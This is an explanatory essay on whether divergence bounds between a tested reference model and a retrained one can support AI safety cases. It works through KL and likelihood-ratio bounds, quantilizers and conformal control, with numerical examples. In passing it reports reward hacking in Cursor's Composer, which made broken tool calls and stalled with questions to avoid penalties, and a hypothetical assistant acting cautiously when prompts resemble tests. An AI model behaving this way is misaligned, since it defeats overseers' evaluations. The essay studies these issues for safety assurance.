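# Divergence bounds as premises in safety cases for adaptive AI systems

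## The argument from closeness to a reference model, and its terms

A divergence bound is a limit on how far one statistical model's behaviour may depart from another's. In AI safety, the two models are usually an earlier, tested version of a system and a later version changed by further training. If the later version stays within a measured distance of the earlier one, its developer may want to conclude that the earlier test results still hold. This inference, called the reference argument, appeals to developers because they now retrain some products faster than anyone can assess them. It is usually part of a larger argument, the safety case.

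### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale fire of 1957. The offshore oil and rail industries adopted it after their own disasters. The regulator sets a goal, and the operator has to argue that it has met it. There is no robust evidence that the approach works, as Habli and colleagues acknowledge, and industries have adopted it mostly because it looks sensible.

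*Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard division into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, for example that an assistant causes harm in no more than one conversation in 100,000. Evidence is whatever establishes the relevant facts, such as test results or operating records. The argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. Every argument also takes for granted some assumptions about the setting, such as that customers will keep asking the same sorts of questions. A premise is a claim that the argument relies on and that needs its own evidence. Many weak safety cases probably go wrong by treating a premise as an assumption.

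### Why an update breaks it

The evidence in a safety case concerns a specific model. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing keeps the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, the same from evaluation through deployment, so the evaluation results apply to the model that people use.

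The essay then imagines a coding assistant, CodeBot, whose behavior changes as it keeps learning after release, without any attacker being involved. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware and gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities. Over six months, it becomes better at exploiting software as security researchers discuss their work with it. Users who push back against a refusal mostly have honest reasons, so training on user satisfaction gradually makes CodeBot less likely to refuse. CodeBot may also learn to behave more cautiously whenever a prompt resembles a test, in which case repeating the tests would not reveal the change.

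These cases are invented, and according to the essay, continual learning at scale had not yet reached frontier models as of January 2026. But a commercial product was already using something fairly close to it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how Cursor, a code editor, trains the model that predicts a programmer's next edit. (Cursor has since become Grok Build; see Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026.) The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and is rewarded when users accept its suggestions and penalized when they reject them. The training method works only on data from the current version of the model, so the company has to release new versions constantly. Rolling out a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

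In March 2026 the company extended the approach to Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can ship an improved checkpoint as often as every five hours. Before each release, it runs the new version against its test suites to check for significant regressions. The only suite named in their account, CursorBench, measures coding performance.

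The same account gives two examples of training that produced unintended behaviour. The engineers at first discarded any training example in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, and Composer began to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, thereby avoiding the penalty. Later it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalised for code it did not write. The engineers corrected both faults, and neither seems to have endangered anyone. But both arose from live training, and tests of an earlier checkpoint could not have shown them.

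Unlike CodeBot, Composer uses checkpoints that stay fixed while in service, so there is always a definite model to test or to compare with an earlier one. But the developer has little time to do this. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of one published safety case, which argued that a Google DeepMind model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims of its own. The review took six people about a day a week for three months. A product that shipped a checkpoint every five hours would ship more than 400 in that time.

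The cautious response is to let the safety case lapse whenever the model changes. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes such a case, with a claim window of three months, for a company it calls RobotCorp. If the underlying model changes, for example from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 2.6, the system must be revalidated before it may merge code again. Revalidation is workable for a few updates a year, but it is hard to see how it could work for several a day.

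The alternative is a rule that carries old evidence over to a new model. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao attaches to each piece of evidence a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, of the model it came from. Changing the model changes the fingerprint, and the evidence then applies to the new version only through a stated propagation rule, which computes what still holds. The reference argument is in effect a proposal for such a rule. Oxford AIGI lists a version of it, called "drift bounds", among the possible responses to expiring evaluations. Deployed models would have to stay within a measurable distance of their evaluated state, and too much drift would trigger a new evaluation. Oxford AIGI says that none of the listed responses is fully developed.

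### Measuring the distance

A language model has no single answer to a prompt. Given an input $x$, which may include the whole conversation so far, it assigns a probability to every possible output $y$. It builds that probability one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{k} p(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})$$

Let $p$ stand for the reference model, the fixed earlier version that the assessors examined, and $q$ for the updated model, the version in service after one or more rounds of further training. The likelihood ratio of an output compares the two:

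$$\frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

A ratio of 5 means that the updated model is five times as likely as the reference to give that output. A likelihood-ratio bound caps this number for every output at once. (Mathematicians would describe it as a bound on the Rényi divergence of infinite order.)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is an average where the likelihood-ratio bound is a cap:

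$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}\right]$$

To compute the divergence, one draws outputs from the updated model, takes the logarithm of each output's likelihood ratio (updated model over reference), and averages. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. The order of the models matters, since averaging over the reference's outputs would give a different number. Averaging over the updated model's outputs suits a safety argument because users receive those outputs.

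The difference between an average and a cap is largest for rare events. Suppose a support assistant holds 10 million conversations a month, and its operator can tolerate one harmful conversation in 100,000, or 100 a month. Suppose also that the reference model causes harm in one conversation in a million, or 10 a month, and that an updated model does so in one in 10,000, or 1,000 a month. Harmful outputs are then a hundred times as likely as under the reference model, and the assistant causes harm at ten times the tolerable rate. If the harmless outputs keep their proportions to one another, the KL divergence between the two models is about 0.00036 nats, counting the assistant's side of a conversation as one output. For comparison, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with a target of 8 nats on outputs only 24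 tokens long.

The KL penalty entered the training of language models through work such as *Sequence Tutor* (2016), which trained a sequence model to increase a reward while keeping it close to the original. Ziegler and colleagues then applied the penalty to rewards learned from human judgements. They used it to keep optimisation stable and to stop the model from exploiting errors in the learned reward, not to provide assurance.

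Developers have therefore treated the penalty as a training choice, keeping or dropping it depending on results. Two papers take opposite positions on it, for reasons that have little to do with safety cases. *DAPO* (2025), which presents a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, leaves the penalty out on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length may have to move far from its starting point. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for keeping it, partly because models trained on right-or-wrong rewards tend to lose diversity in their answers.

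A penalty also does not bound divergence. Ziegler and colleagues found that training runs with the same penalty weight and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, and for some experiments they adjusted the weight during training to reach a chosen divergence. A developer who can show only that training included a KL term has shown that departure from the reference was penalised. How far the model departed has to be measured separately. The same caution applies to anchoring in general, meaning any training or decoding that penalises or limits departure from the reference.

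Measuring the divergence seems worthwhile because it tracks how much an update disturbs a model's behaviour. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, trained 256 variants of language models, each with an update meant to change behaviour on a declared range of inputs, and counted how often decisions changed outside that range. This count had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the KL divergence from the previous model on those outside inputs. However, the decisions were mostly answers to multiple-choice questions, and a changed answer need not be a harmful one.

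### The four premises

Suppose that the operator of the support assistant paid for a thorough assessment of the reference model and has since retrained it on live conversations. The operator wants to claim that the updated assistant still causes harm in no more than one conversation in 100,000, and does not want to repeat the assessment. To get there from a divergence bound, the operator needs four premises:

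1. The operator has measured the reference risk, which is the rate at which the reference model produces harmful events on a stated input distribution (the mix of prompts, contexts and histories that the model meets in use).
2. The operator has defined the harmful-event class, which is the set of outputs or interactions that the safety case counts as harm.
3. The bound covers the inputs that will arrive.
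4. The operator has verified the bound, and has not just estimated it from samples.

The calculation starts from the reference model's risk, because a divergence measures only how far the updated model is from the reference, not how safe the reference is. If the operator can accept harm in at most one conversation in 100,000, a reference that causes harm in one in a million leaves room for a tenfold increase. A reference already at the limit leaves no room, so any bound that permits an increase is too loose. If nobody has measured the reference's rate of harm, the operator knows only that the updated model is similar to a model of unknown safety.

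The harmful-event class determines which events are counted in that starting number. The safety case needs this definition of harm, even though the mathematics of divergence does not, since a cap on every output is also a cap on every set of outputs. Suppose the assessors counted dangerous advice about electrical repairs but overlooked leaks of customers' addresses. The operator can then carry over a rate for the advice but not for the leaks, however close the two models are.

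The divergence and the reference risk both depend on which inputs the models receive. Two models can be close on some inputs and far apart on others, because $p$ and $q$ both depend on $x$, and the reference risk is a rate on a particular mix of inputs. If an operator measured both on last spring's conversations, the results describe the inputs customers sent then. When the company launches a new product, or when somebody tries to provoke the assistant, the assistant may receive inputs on which nobody has compared the models or tested the reference.

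How the divergence figure can be verified depends on whether the bound is estimated or enforced. An estimated bound is computed from sampled inputs and outputs and guarantees nothing beyond them. An enforced bound holds by construction, because the system blocks or reshapes any output that would exceed it. In the example above, the update raised the rate of harm to one conversation in 10,000, so a sample of 1,000 conversations from the updated assistant would contain no harmful one about nine times out of ten. An operator who computed a divergence from such a sample would usually get a reassuring figure from data that did not show the important change.

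Once all four premises are in place, the last step is an inequality that combines the reference model's risk with the divergence bound to give an upper limit on the updated model's risk. The strength of this result depends on whether the bound is a cap or an average. Strength in one premise does not make up for weakness in another. Even a very tight bound does not support the argument if it covers the wrong inputs, and a careful definition of harm does not help an operator who never measured how often the reference model caused that harm.

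There are three views of what closeness to a reference model can prove. The most hopeful is that a bounded likelihood ratio limits the updated model's risk relative to the reference's. If no output can become more than three times as likely, for example, no class of harmful outputs can either. A more modest view is that closeness only limits what must be re-examined, by showing which of the old evidence probably still holds after an update. This view fits EU and US rules that let developers declare certain changes in advance. The sceptical view is that a small divergence does not restrain an optimised model, because training can concentrate even a small change on the rare outputs that do the harm.

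## The view that a bounded likelihood ratio carries the reference's risk over

The most hopeful view has a short proof behind it. Fix an input $x$, and suppose that no output is more than $c$ times as likely under the updated model $q$ as under the reference model $p$:

$$q(y \mid x) \le c \, p(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every } y$$

Now take any set of outputs $E$. Its probability is the sum of the probabilities of its members, so the cap carries over from single outputs to the whole set:

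$$q(E \mid x) = \sum_{y \in E} q(y \mid x) \le c \sum_{y \in E} p(y \mid x) = c \, p(E \mid x)$$

Averaging over inputs gives the same inequality for rates, as long as both rates are taken over the same input distribution. The updated model's rate of harm is therefore at most $c$ times the reference risk.

Suppose the support assistant's assessors had found harm in 2 conversations per million, instead of the 1 assumed earlier. With $c = 5$, the updated assistant would cause harm in at most 10 per million, which is the operator's limit of one in 100,000. In a month of 10 million conversations, the expected number of harmful ones could rise from 20 to as many as 100.

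The proof uses only the probability of $E$ under the reference. The operator therefore has to know how often the reference model caused harm, but does not need a filter that recognises harm in the updated model's outputs. The bound also holds regardless of how the update was made. Provided the cap held, even a malicious engineer who knew which outputs were harmful and trained the model to produce them could raise their rate at most fivefold. The same argument covers harms of different severity. If each output is assigned a severity of zero or more, the expected severity rises by at most a factor of $c$.

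No weaker condition guarantees this bound for every set of outputs. If a single output had a ratio above $c$, the set containing only that output would violate the bound. The bound also cannot be tightened, because when $c = 5$ an update can make every harmful output exactly five times as likely and every harmless one slightly less likely.

The operator has to be careful about what counts as one output. If users respond in the same way to the same words, the likelihood ratio of a whole conversation is the product of the ratios of the assistant's replies. A cap of 5 on each reply then allows a ratio of $5^{10}$, or nearly 10 million, over ten replies. To keep the whole ten-reply conversation within a factor of 5, the cap on each reply would have to be about 1.17.

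### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed a kind of AI agent around such a cap, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the work. Taylor was concerned about agents that maximise an imperfect objective, such as an agent that tries to make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, for example the actions a person would be likely to take. It ranks the actions by how well they serve the objective, then picks one at random from the top fraction, in proportion to the actions' probabilities in the base distribution.

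If the top fraction is $f$, every action in it becomes $1/f$ times as likely as under the base distribution (with a small adjustment at the boundary), and every other action becomes impossible. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states as a lemma that no action becomes more than $1/f$ times as likely. The agent's expected cost is therefore at most $1/f$ times that of the base distribution, or 10 times for the top tenth and 100 times for the top hundredth, even though the agent isn't told what the costs are.

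Taylor also proved that, among strategies with the same largest likelihood ratio, the quantilizer does best on the stated objective. The proof matters for safety cases because it shows that the worst case depends only on that ratio. Since the cost function is unknown, the entire cost might lie on the action whose probability a strategy has raised by the largest factor, and the expected cost would then rise by exactly that factor. *When to use quantilization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains why adding a penalty for unusual actions falls short. An agent that maximises the objective minus such a penalty still tends to settle on one action, and if that action was rare under the base distribution, the ratio can be very large.

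The guarantee does assume that no hidden benefits offset the hidden harms. Carey considers the case where hidden effects can also be arbitrarily good. The base distribution's harms might then have been tolerable only because rare, very good actions made up for them, and a quantilizer might drop those actions. In that case, only plain imitation has a guarantee. A safety case that counts harmful events avoids this problem, because a count cannot go below zero.

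It is less clear whether the guarantee holds for a trained system. Carey compared quantilizers with imitation and with ordinary reinforcement learning on three simulated tasks, using between 380 and 3,835 demonstrations for each. The reinforcement learners gamed the stated objective every time, and the quantilizers outperformed them. The results against imitation were mixed. A quantilizer using the top hundredth did substantially better at controlling a hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse at driving a car up a hill and at video pinball, the only task to which the guarantee applied. Carey notes that the learners saw only samples from the base distribution and only approximated the ideal quantilizer. The theorem does not cover that approximation, and it would likewise not cover a model trained towards a cap if the operator never checked that the cap held.

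Another weakness, according to MIRI, is that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Compounding alone is a problem, since a factor of 10 at each of ten steps allows a factor of 10 billion over the sequence. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm for computing the best policy when the environment has finitely many states.

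### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, put the same inequality to work on copyright. A developer who has trained a model on a copyrighted novel would like to show that the model is unlikely to reproduce it. Their definition compares the model with a "safe" model that had no access to the novel in training. A model is $k$-near access-free if, for every prompt and every copyrighted work, its divergence from the safe model for that work is at most $k$ bits. When the divergence is the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio, $k$ bits amounts to a cap of $2^k$, and for any event $E$:

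$$q(E \mid x) \le 2^{k} \, \mathrm{safe}(E \mid x)$$

Their proof takes one line and is the summation given above.

Vyas and colleagues describe how to build a model that meets the definition. They split the training data in two so that each copyrighted work appears in only one half, and train a model on each half. For any work, the model trained without it is the safe one. They then give each output the smaller of its two probabilities, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. In their example, each model reproduces one memorised work half the time and never reproduces the other model's. The combined model reproduces neither work, and no output is more than twice as likely under it as under either of the original models.

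Another of their methods draws an output from an ordinary model, discards it if the log-ratio to any safe model exceeds $k$, and draws again. Discarding outputs makes the remaining ones more likely, so the guaranteed cap on the ratio is $2^k$ divided by the chance that the filter accepts a draw. If the filter accepts half of all draws, a ratio threshold of $2^k = 5$ guarantees only a cap of 10. An operator who used the threshold as the bound in a safety case would then be claiming twice as much protection as the proof supports.

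The inequality works well for copyright because the chance that a model reproduces a long text it has never seen should shrink exponentially with the text's length. If that chance were $2^{-500}$, a cap of $2^{50}$ would still keep it to at most $2^{-450}$. For the support assistant, the reference risk is 2 in a million and the cap can be no higher than 5, or about 2.3 bits for an entire conversation.

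*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that near access-free models can let a user recover training text word for word, even though the inequality holds. In one construction, the user sends a fixed series of prompts, and each reply reveals $k$ bits of the training data. In another, a single prompt that describes only a work's ideas, which copyright does not protect, makes the model reproduce the work. Cohen expects the safe model's chance of copying to be tiny when the prompt is independent of the work, but the prompt in the second construction is not independent because it is built from the work's ideas.

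These results do not contradict the event bound. The series of prompts exploits compounding, which also occurs over ten replies in a conversation. The prompt built from ideas matters because the bound multiplies the reference's probability on the specific prompt it receives, so a rate of 2 in a million for ordinary customers is a poor guide when somebody has written a prompt to extract another customer's address.

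### What a KL bound permits

The training penalties that developers commonly use limit the KL divergence, which is an average. To see how much harm an average permits, merge all the outputs into two outcomes, harmful and harmless. Merging outcomes can only lower a KL divergence, because it hides differences between the models. Let $r$ be the probability of harm under the reference and $s$ its probability under the updated model. Then

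$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) \ge s \ln\frac{s}{r} + (1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{1-r}$$

A given KL bound permits a rate of harm up to the largest $s$ for which the right-hand side stays within the bound. The inequality also holds when the divergence and both rates are averages over the same inputs. The table shows the results for a reference model that causes harm in one conversation in a million, or 10 times a month if it has 10 million conversations a month.

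| KL bound (nats) | Highest possible rate of harm | Harmful conversations per 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | about 950,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | about 119,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.16% | about 15,700 |
| 0.001 | 0.023% | about 2,300 |
| 0.000014 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 0.00000039 | 0.0002% | 20 |

A KL bound must be extremely small to limit harm as well as a modest cap on the likelihood ratio does. With a reference rate of 1 in a million, ensuring that the rate of harm no more than doubles requires a bound of about $3.9 \times 10^{-7}$ nats. With a reference rate of 2 in a million, matching the guarantee of a fivefold cap requires about $8 \times 10^{-6}$ nats.

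The inequality is tight, because a model can reach these rates. Multiplying the reference model's probability of every harmful output by $s/r$, and of every harmless output by $(1-s)/(1-r)$, gives a model that causes harm at rate $s$ and whose KL divergence equals the right-hand side exactly. At 1 nat, harmful outputs become about 95,000 times as likely and harmless ones lose about a tenth of their probability. The harmful outputs contribute about 1.09 nats to the average, and the harmless ones subtract about 0.09. How close real training comes to this worst case is an empirical question.

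If instead the logarithm of every likelihood ratio is at most 1 nat, no output is more than 2.7 times as likely as before, and the rate of harm is at most 2.7 in a million. If only the average of the logarithm is bounded at 1 nat, the rate of harm can reach 95,000 in a million.

Under a KL bound, a safer reference model does not help much either. With a bound of 1 nat, lowering the reference's rate of harm from one in a million to one in a billion lowers the limit on the adapted model's rate only from 9.5% to 5.9%. With a cap on the likelihood ratio, the same change would lower the limit a thousandfold. An operator who paid for a very thorough assessment of the reference would lose most of its benefit by relying on a KL bound.

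Pinsker's inequality, the textbook way to bound changes in event probabilities using KL divergence, is looser still. At 0.01 nats, it allows an event's probability to rise by 7 percentage points.

Vyas and colleagues do offer an event bound for KL divergence, but it requires the log-ratio to stay close to its average on all but a fraction $\delta$ of the model's outputs. An event's probability is then at most $\delta$ plus slightly more than $2^k$ times its probability under the safe model. For the support assistant, $\delta$ would have to be well below one in 100,000. To establish that, the operator would need to know how the log-ratio behaves on the rarest outputs, which a KL figure does not show.

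### Between an average and a cap

Statisticians who study rare failures ran into this problem before AI developers did. Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013), in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, observe that the usual bounds based on KL divergence are not useful for rare events. They turn to the Rényi divergences, a family with an adjustable order $\alpha$. For $\alpha > 1$, in the most common scaling,

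$$D_\alpha(q \,\|\, p) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \ln \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha - 1}\right]$$

As $\alpha$ falls to 1, this generally approaches the KL divergence. As it grows, large ratios count for more and more, until at infinite order only the largest ratio matters. In this scaling, the bound that Atar and colleagues give for any event is

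$$q(E \mid x) \le \left(e^{D_\alpha} \, p(E \mid x)\right)^{(\alpha - 1)/\alpha}$$

With a reference rate of one in a million and a divergence of 1 nat, the bound at order 2 is about 1,650 in a million, far above the operator's limit of one in 100,000. At order 10 it is 9.8 in a million, just inside the limit, and at infinite order it is 2.7 in a million. So an operator who cannot secure a strict cap might still make a useful argument from a high-order divergence. However, a high-order divergence depends heavily on rare outputs with large ratios, which a sample is likely to miss.

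Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, explain the pattern in terms of moments. The KL divergence is the mean of the log-ratio, but controlling rare events requires controlling all the log-ratio's moments. They also object to assuming a cap on the ratio, which they call untenable in many cases. In one example, they fit a model of battery failure to 124 failure times, very few of them early. A cap would exclude any alternative in which the chance of failure falls off more slowly towards time zero than it does in the model, and an engineer would certainly want to test for that.

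Their objection is weaker for language models, because a developer can compute the probability each model assigns to an output and block the output if the ratio is too high. But it is still a good reason not to assume that an updated model satisfies a useful cap on the ratio when nothing enforces one.

Some common procedures do bound the likelihood ratio. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ outputs from the reference and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. An output can win only if it is among the $n$ draws, so it becomes at most $n$ times as likely. The standard bound on the procedure's KL divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 nats for $n = 16$. Mroueh and Nitsure's *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* extends this kind of bound to other divergences. If the reference's rate of harm is one in a million, an operator who knew only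 the 1.8-nat figure could not rule out harm in 16.5% of outputs, while one who knew how the procedure worked could promise at most 16 in a million.

The direction of a KL divergence also matters. If the operator scores stored transcripts from the original assessment under the updated model, the result estimates $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$, an average over the reference's outputs, which are hardly ever harmful. When the reference risk is very small, a bound of $D$ nats in this direction permits a rate of harm of about $1 - e^{-D}$, which is 63% at 1 nat and 1% at 0.01 nats. It permits almost as much even if the reference never causes harm, whereas in the direction used so far, an output that is impossible under the reference would make the divergence infinite.

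A different measure of distance might avoid some of these difficulties. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated robots and limits the risk of high-cost episodes by comparing the distribution of costs with a safe reference distribution. The limit is the reference's risk plus a constant times the Stein discrepancy, which measures the distance between the two distributions. That added term would have to be smaller than one in 100,000 to help the support assistant's operator. The method may well make training safer, but its reference is a specification of acceptable costs rather than an earlier, tested system, so it does not carry over evidence from an assessed model.

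### Choosing the cap from data

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, come closest to turning the capped ratio into a working procedure. Their paper, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, starts from a safe policy (here, the reference model) and an optimised policy whose risk nobody has measured. The user states a tolerance for risk, and the method works out how far the optimised policy may depart from the safe one:

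1. The operator runs the safe policy and records whether each output broke a constraint. Some of these records go into training the optimised policy, and the rest are for calibration.
2. For a given threshold $\beta$, the method clips the optimised policy. Each output gets the smaller of two numbers, its probability under the optimised policy and $\beta$ times its probability under the safe policy. The method then rescales the results to sum to one. A very small $\beta$ gives back the safe policy, and a very large one gives the optimised policy.
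3. To predict the clipped policy's risk without running it, the method weights each calibration record by how much likelier that output has become. It also adds a pessimistic term, which assumes that the next output will be as bad as possible and gives it the largest weight.
4. The method tries values of $\beta$ in increasing order, stops when the predicted risk exceeds the tolerance, and keeps the last value that passed.
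5. In use, the system draws outputs from one of the two policies and rejects some of them, so that those it releases follow the clipped distribution.

As with near access-freeness, rescaling after clipping changes the cap from $\beta$ to $\beta$ divided by the total probability left, so the event bound has to use this new cap.

The calibration step can allow more freedom than the event bound alone. With a reference risk of 2 in a million and a limit of 10 in a million, the event bound never permits a cap above 5, because it has to hold even if the update favours exactly the harmful outputs. Prinster and colleagues use the records to check whether it does. If the outputs that became more likely were harmless, the method can accept a much larger departure. This advantage depends on having enough harmful records, and a good reference model produces very few.

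The guarantee requires the safe policy's true risk to be within the tolerance already, which repeats the first of the four premises. It also requires that the mix of inputs stay the same and that the developer be able to compute both policies' probabilities. It covers only the average risk over inputs and possible calibration sets, not the risk for any particular user or prompt. The risk can still exceed the tolerance by an amount that depends on how much the chosen $\beta$ would change if one calibration record were different. If losses run from 0 to 1 and the tolerance is one in 100,000, the relative change in $\beta$ has to be well below one part in 100,000 for the excess to be negligible. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which Prinster and colleagues approximate in practice because computing them exactly takes too much computation.

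They report three main experiments. In the first, they filtered claims out of medical answers that GPT-3.5-Turbo had written, to limit the share of false claims among those that remained. The share stayed at or below every target they tried, and the filter kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives did. This experiment tested a related method for setting a filter's threshold and did not involve clipping a policy.

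The second experiment did use clipping. On three datasets, a learner chose which points to add to its training set, under a constraint that made some choices infeasible. With a tolerance of 0.2, the method kept the rate of infeasible choices at the target while the learner's prediction error fell. On some datasets, the error ended up lower than it did without any control.

In the third, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences in a synthetic test modelled on protein design. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. The method held the infeasibility rate to the chosen tolerance. Tolerances above 0.6 gave slightly better final results than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

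These results are good evidence that the procedure works when violations are common. A tolerance of 0.2 is 20,000 times the support assistant's limit of one in 100,000, and 0.6 is 60,000 times. The pessimistic term gives a rough idea of how many more calibration records the lower limit would require. With a final cap of 5 and $n$ records, the term is about $5/(n+5)$. Meeting a tolerance of 0.2 takes at least 20 records, all harmless. Meeting one in 100,000 takes about 500,000, also all harmless, but a reference model with a risk of 2 in a million would be expected to produce one harmful conversation in that many.

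## The view that closeness only limits what must be re-examined

Engineers in other industries had to decide how to use old safety evidence long before developers of language models did. They usually conclude that if a new system closely resembles one that is already acceptable, assessors can concentrate on the differences. This is a weaker conclusion than the one drawn from a capped likelihood ratio, because the resemblance does not give assessors a risk figure for the new system.

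### Reference systems on the railways

The European Union (2013), in Implementing Regulation 402/2013, gives railway companies three ways to show that the risk from a hazard is acceptable. They can follow a recognised code of practice, compare the system with a similar one, or estimate the risk explicitly. A company that chooses comparison needs a "reference system" that meets four conditions (as the text stood in 2015):

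1. Experience in use has shown that its safety level is acceptable, and it would still qualify for approval in the country where the company plans the change.
2. It has similar functions and interfaces to the new system.
3. It runs under similar operational conditions.
4. It runs under similar environmental conditions.

The company may then accept the risks from every hazard that the reference system covers, without estimating them again. It can limit its search for hazards to checking that the reference is relevant and finding where the new system deviates from it. If it finds deviations, it has to show that the new system is at least as safe, using another reference system, a code of practice or an explicit estimate. If it cannot, it has to add safety measures.

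Suppose a railway wants to fit a door controller that another line has used for years, but with a new obstacle sensor. The old record might cover the hazard of doors opening between stations, while the engineers analyse what happens when the new sensor misses a passenger's hand. The controller inherits the status "acceptable" for a list of hazards, but no numerical value. The regulation also sets no measured distance within which two systems count as similar. The company decides whether they are similar, and an independent body assesses how it applied the process.

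Re-examining only the deviations works for a part with a known job, such as a door sensor, because engineers can list the deviations and trace each one to a hazard. A retrained language model differs from its predecessor in a very large number of weights, and hardly any of them have a job that anyone could name. Engineers would have to find and list changed behaviours instead. A divergence measure might help with that search, even if it proved nothing about risk.

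### Replacing software with a version thought to be better

Software standards can be stricter than the railway rules. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) report in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts a record of past use only for an identical system under identical conditions. They think this may be too harsh. Small changes can ruin a system's reliability but rarely do, so the old evidence is still relevant, though it is hard to say how relevant.

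Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, put numbers on the problem. They consider an old system, such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, and a replacement that its engineers believe to be better. Let $r$ be the old system's failure rate, which for now the engineers know exactly, and let $\gamma$ be their confidence that the new system's rate is no higher. In the worst case consistent with that belief, the new system is exactly as good as the old one if the engineers are right, and fails every time if they are wrong. Its expected failure rate is therefore at most

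$$\gamma r + (1 - \gamma)$$

With an old failure rate of one in 1,000 and 90% confidence, this comes to about 10%, almost all of it from the engineers' doubt about the replacement.

Testing the new system helps a great deal, because a system that always failed would fail its first test. After $n$ tests without a failure, the worst case is a new system that, if it is worse, has some failure rate $z$ that is high enough to matter but low enough to have had a fair chance of passing. The expected rate is then at most the largest value, over all $z$ above $r$, of

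$$\frac{\gamma\, r\,(1-r)^n + (1-\gamma)\, z\,(1-z)^n}{\gamma\,(1-r)^n + (1-\gamma)\,(1-z)^n}$$

The table applies this to the support assistant, whose reference model causes harm in 2 conversations per million and whose operator can accept 10. Each test is one representative conversation, and a reviewer can always tell whether it was harmful.

| Confidence that the update is no worse | Worst-case expected rate of harm before testing | Harmless test conversations needed to reach 10 per million |
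|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | about 35,000 |
| 90% | 10% | about 4,900 |
| 99% | 1% | about 460 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | about 46 |

Establishing the same rate from tests alone would take hundreds of thousands of conversations. A well-founded belief that an update is no worse can remove the need for most of that testing, but without any new tests it provides almost no assurance at these rates. To skip new tests entirely, the operator would need to be about 99.9992% confident.

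The limit applies to an expected rate, so it can be met even when there is a small chance of a much higher rate. In the 99% row, the worst case leaves a chance of about one in 270 that the assistant causes harm in one of every 460 conversations. At 10 million conversations a month, that is roughly 22,000 harmful ones, when the tolerable number is 100. An operator who cares about this possibility as well as the average would want more tests.

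Littlewood and colleagues also show that, in this setting, failure-free testing can bring the limit below $r$ only if the assessors give some weight to the possibility that the old system was much better than $r$, or free of faults. That may be reasonable for simple reactor software, but it seems hard to justify for a language model.

They warn that engineers can be too optimistic about a new system even when they are certain it is no worse than the old one. Suppose the engineers do not know the old system's failure rate exactly, so they apply their spread of beliefs about that rate to the new system and update it as clean tests come in. This looks cautious, but it is optimistic because the improvement may have turned a terrible system into a mediocre one, and clean tests rule out mediocre systems more slowly than terrible ones. In one of their examples, the worst-case expected failure rate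 after 100,000 clean tests is 26 per million, while this method would give about 9.

A better record for the old system does not always help either. Salako and colleagues consider an autonomous vehicle that has driven many miles without a fatality in one city and is about to move to another, where conditions are probably no harder. At first, more fatality-free miles in the first city reduce the number needed in the second. In some versions of the calculation, this benefit peaks at around 500 million miles, after which the number needed in the second city rises, eventually without limit. This happens because the engineers' assumptions allow for the vehicle being very safe in the first city and unsafe in the second, and an excellent record in the first makes that combination relatively more likely. The support assistant's operator therefore cannot choose $\gamma$ without considering how safe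 the reference model is, because a very safe reference is harder to match.

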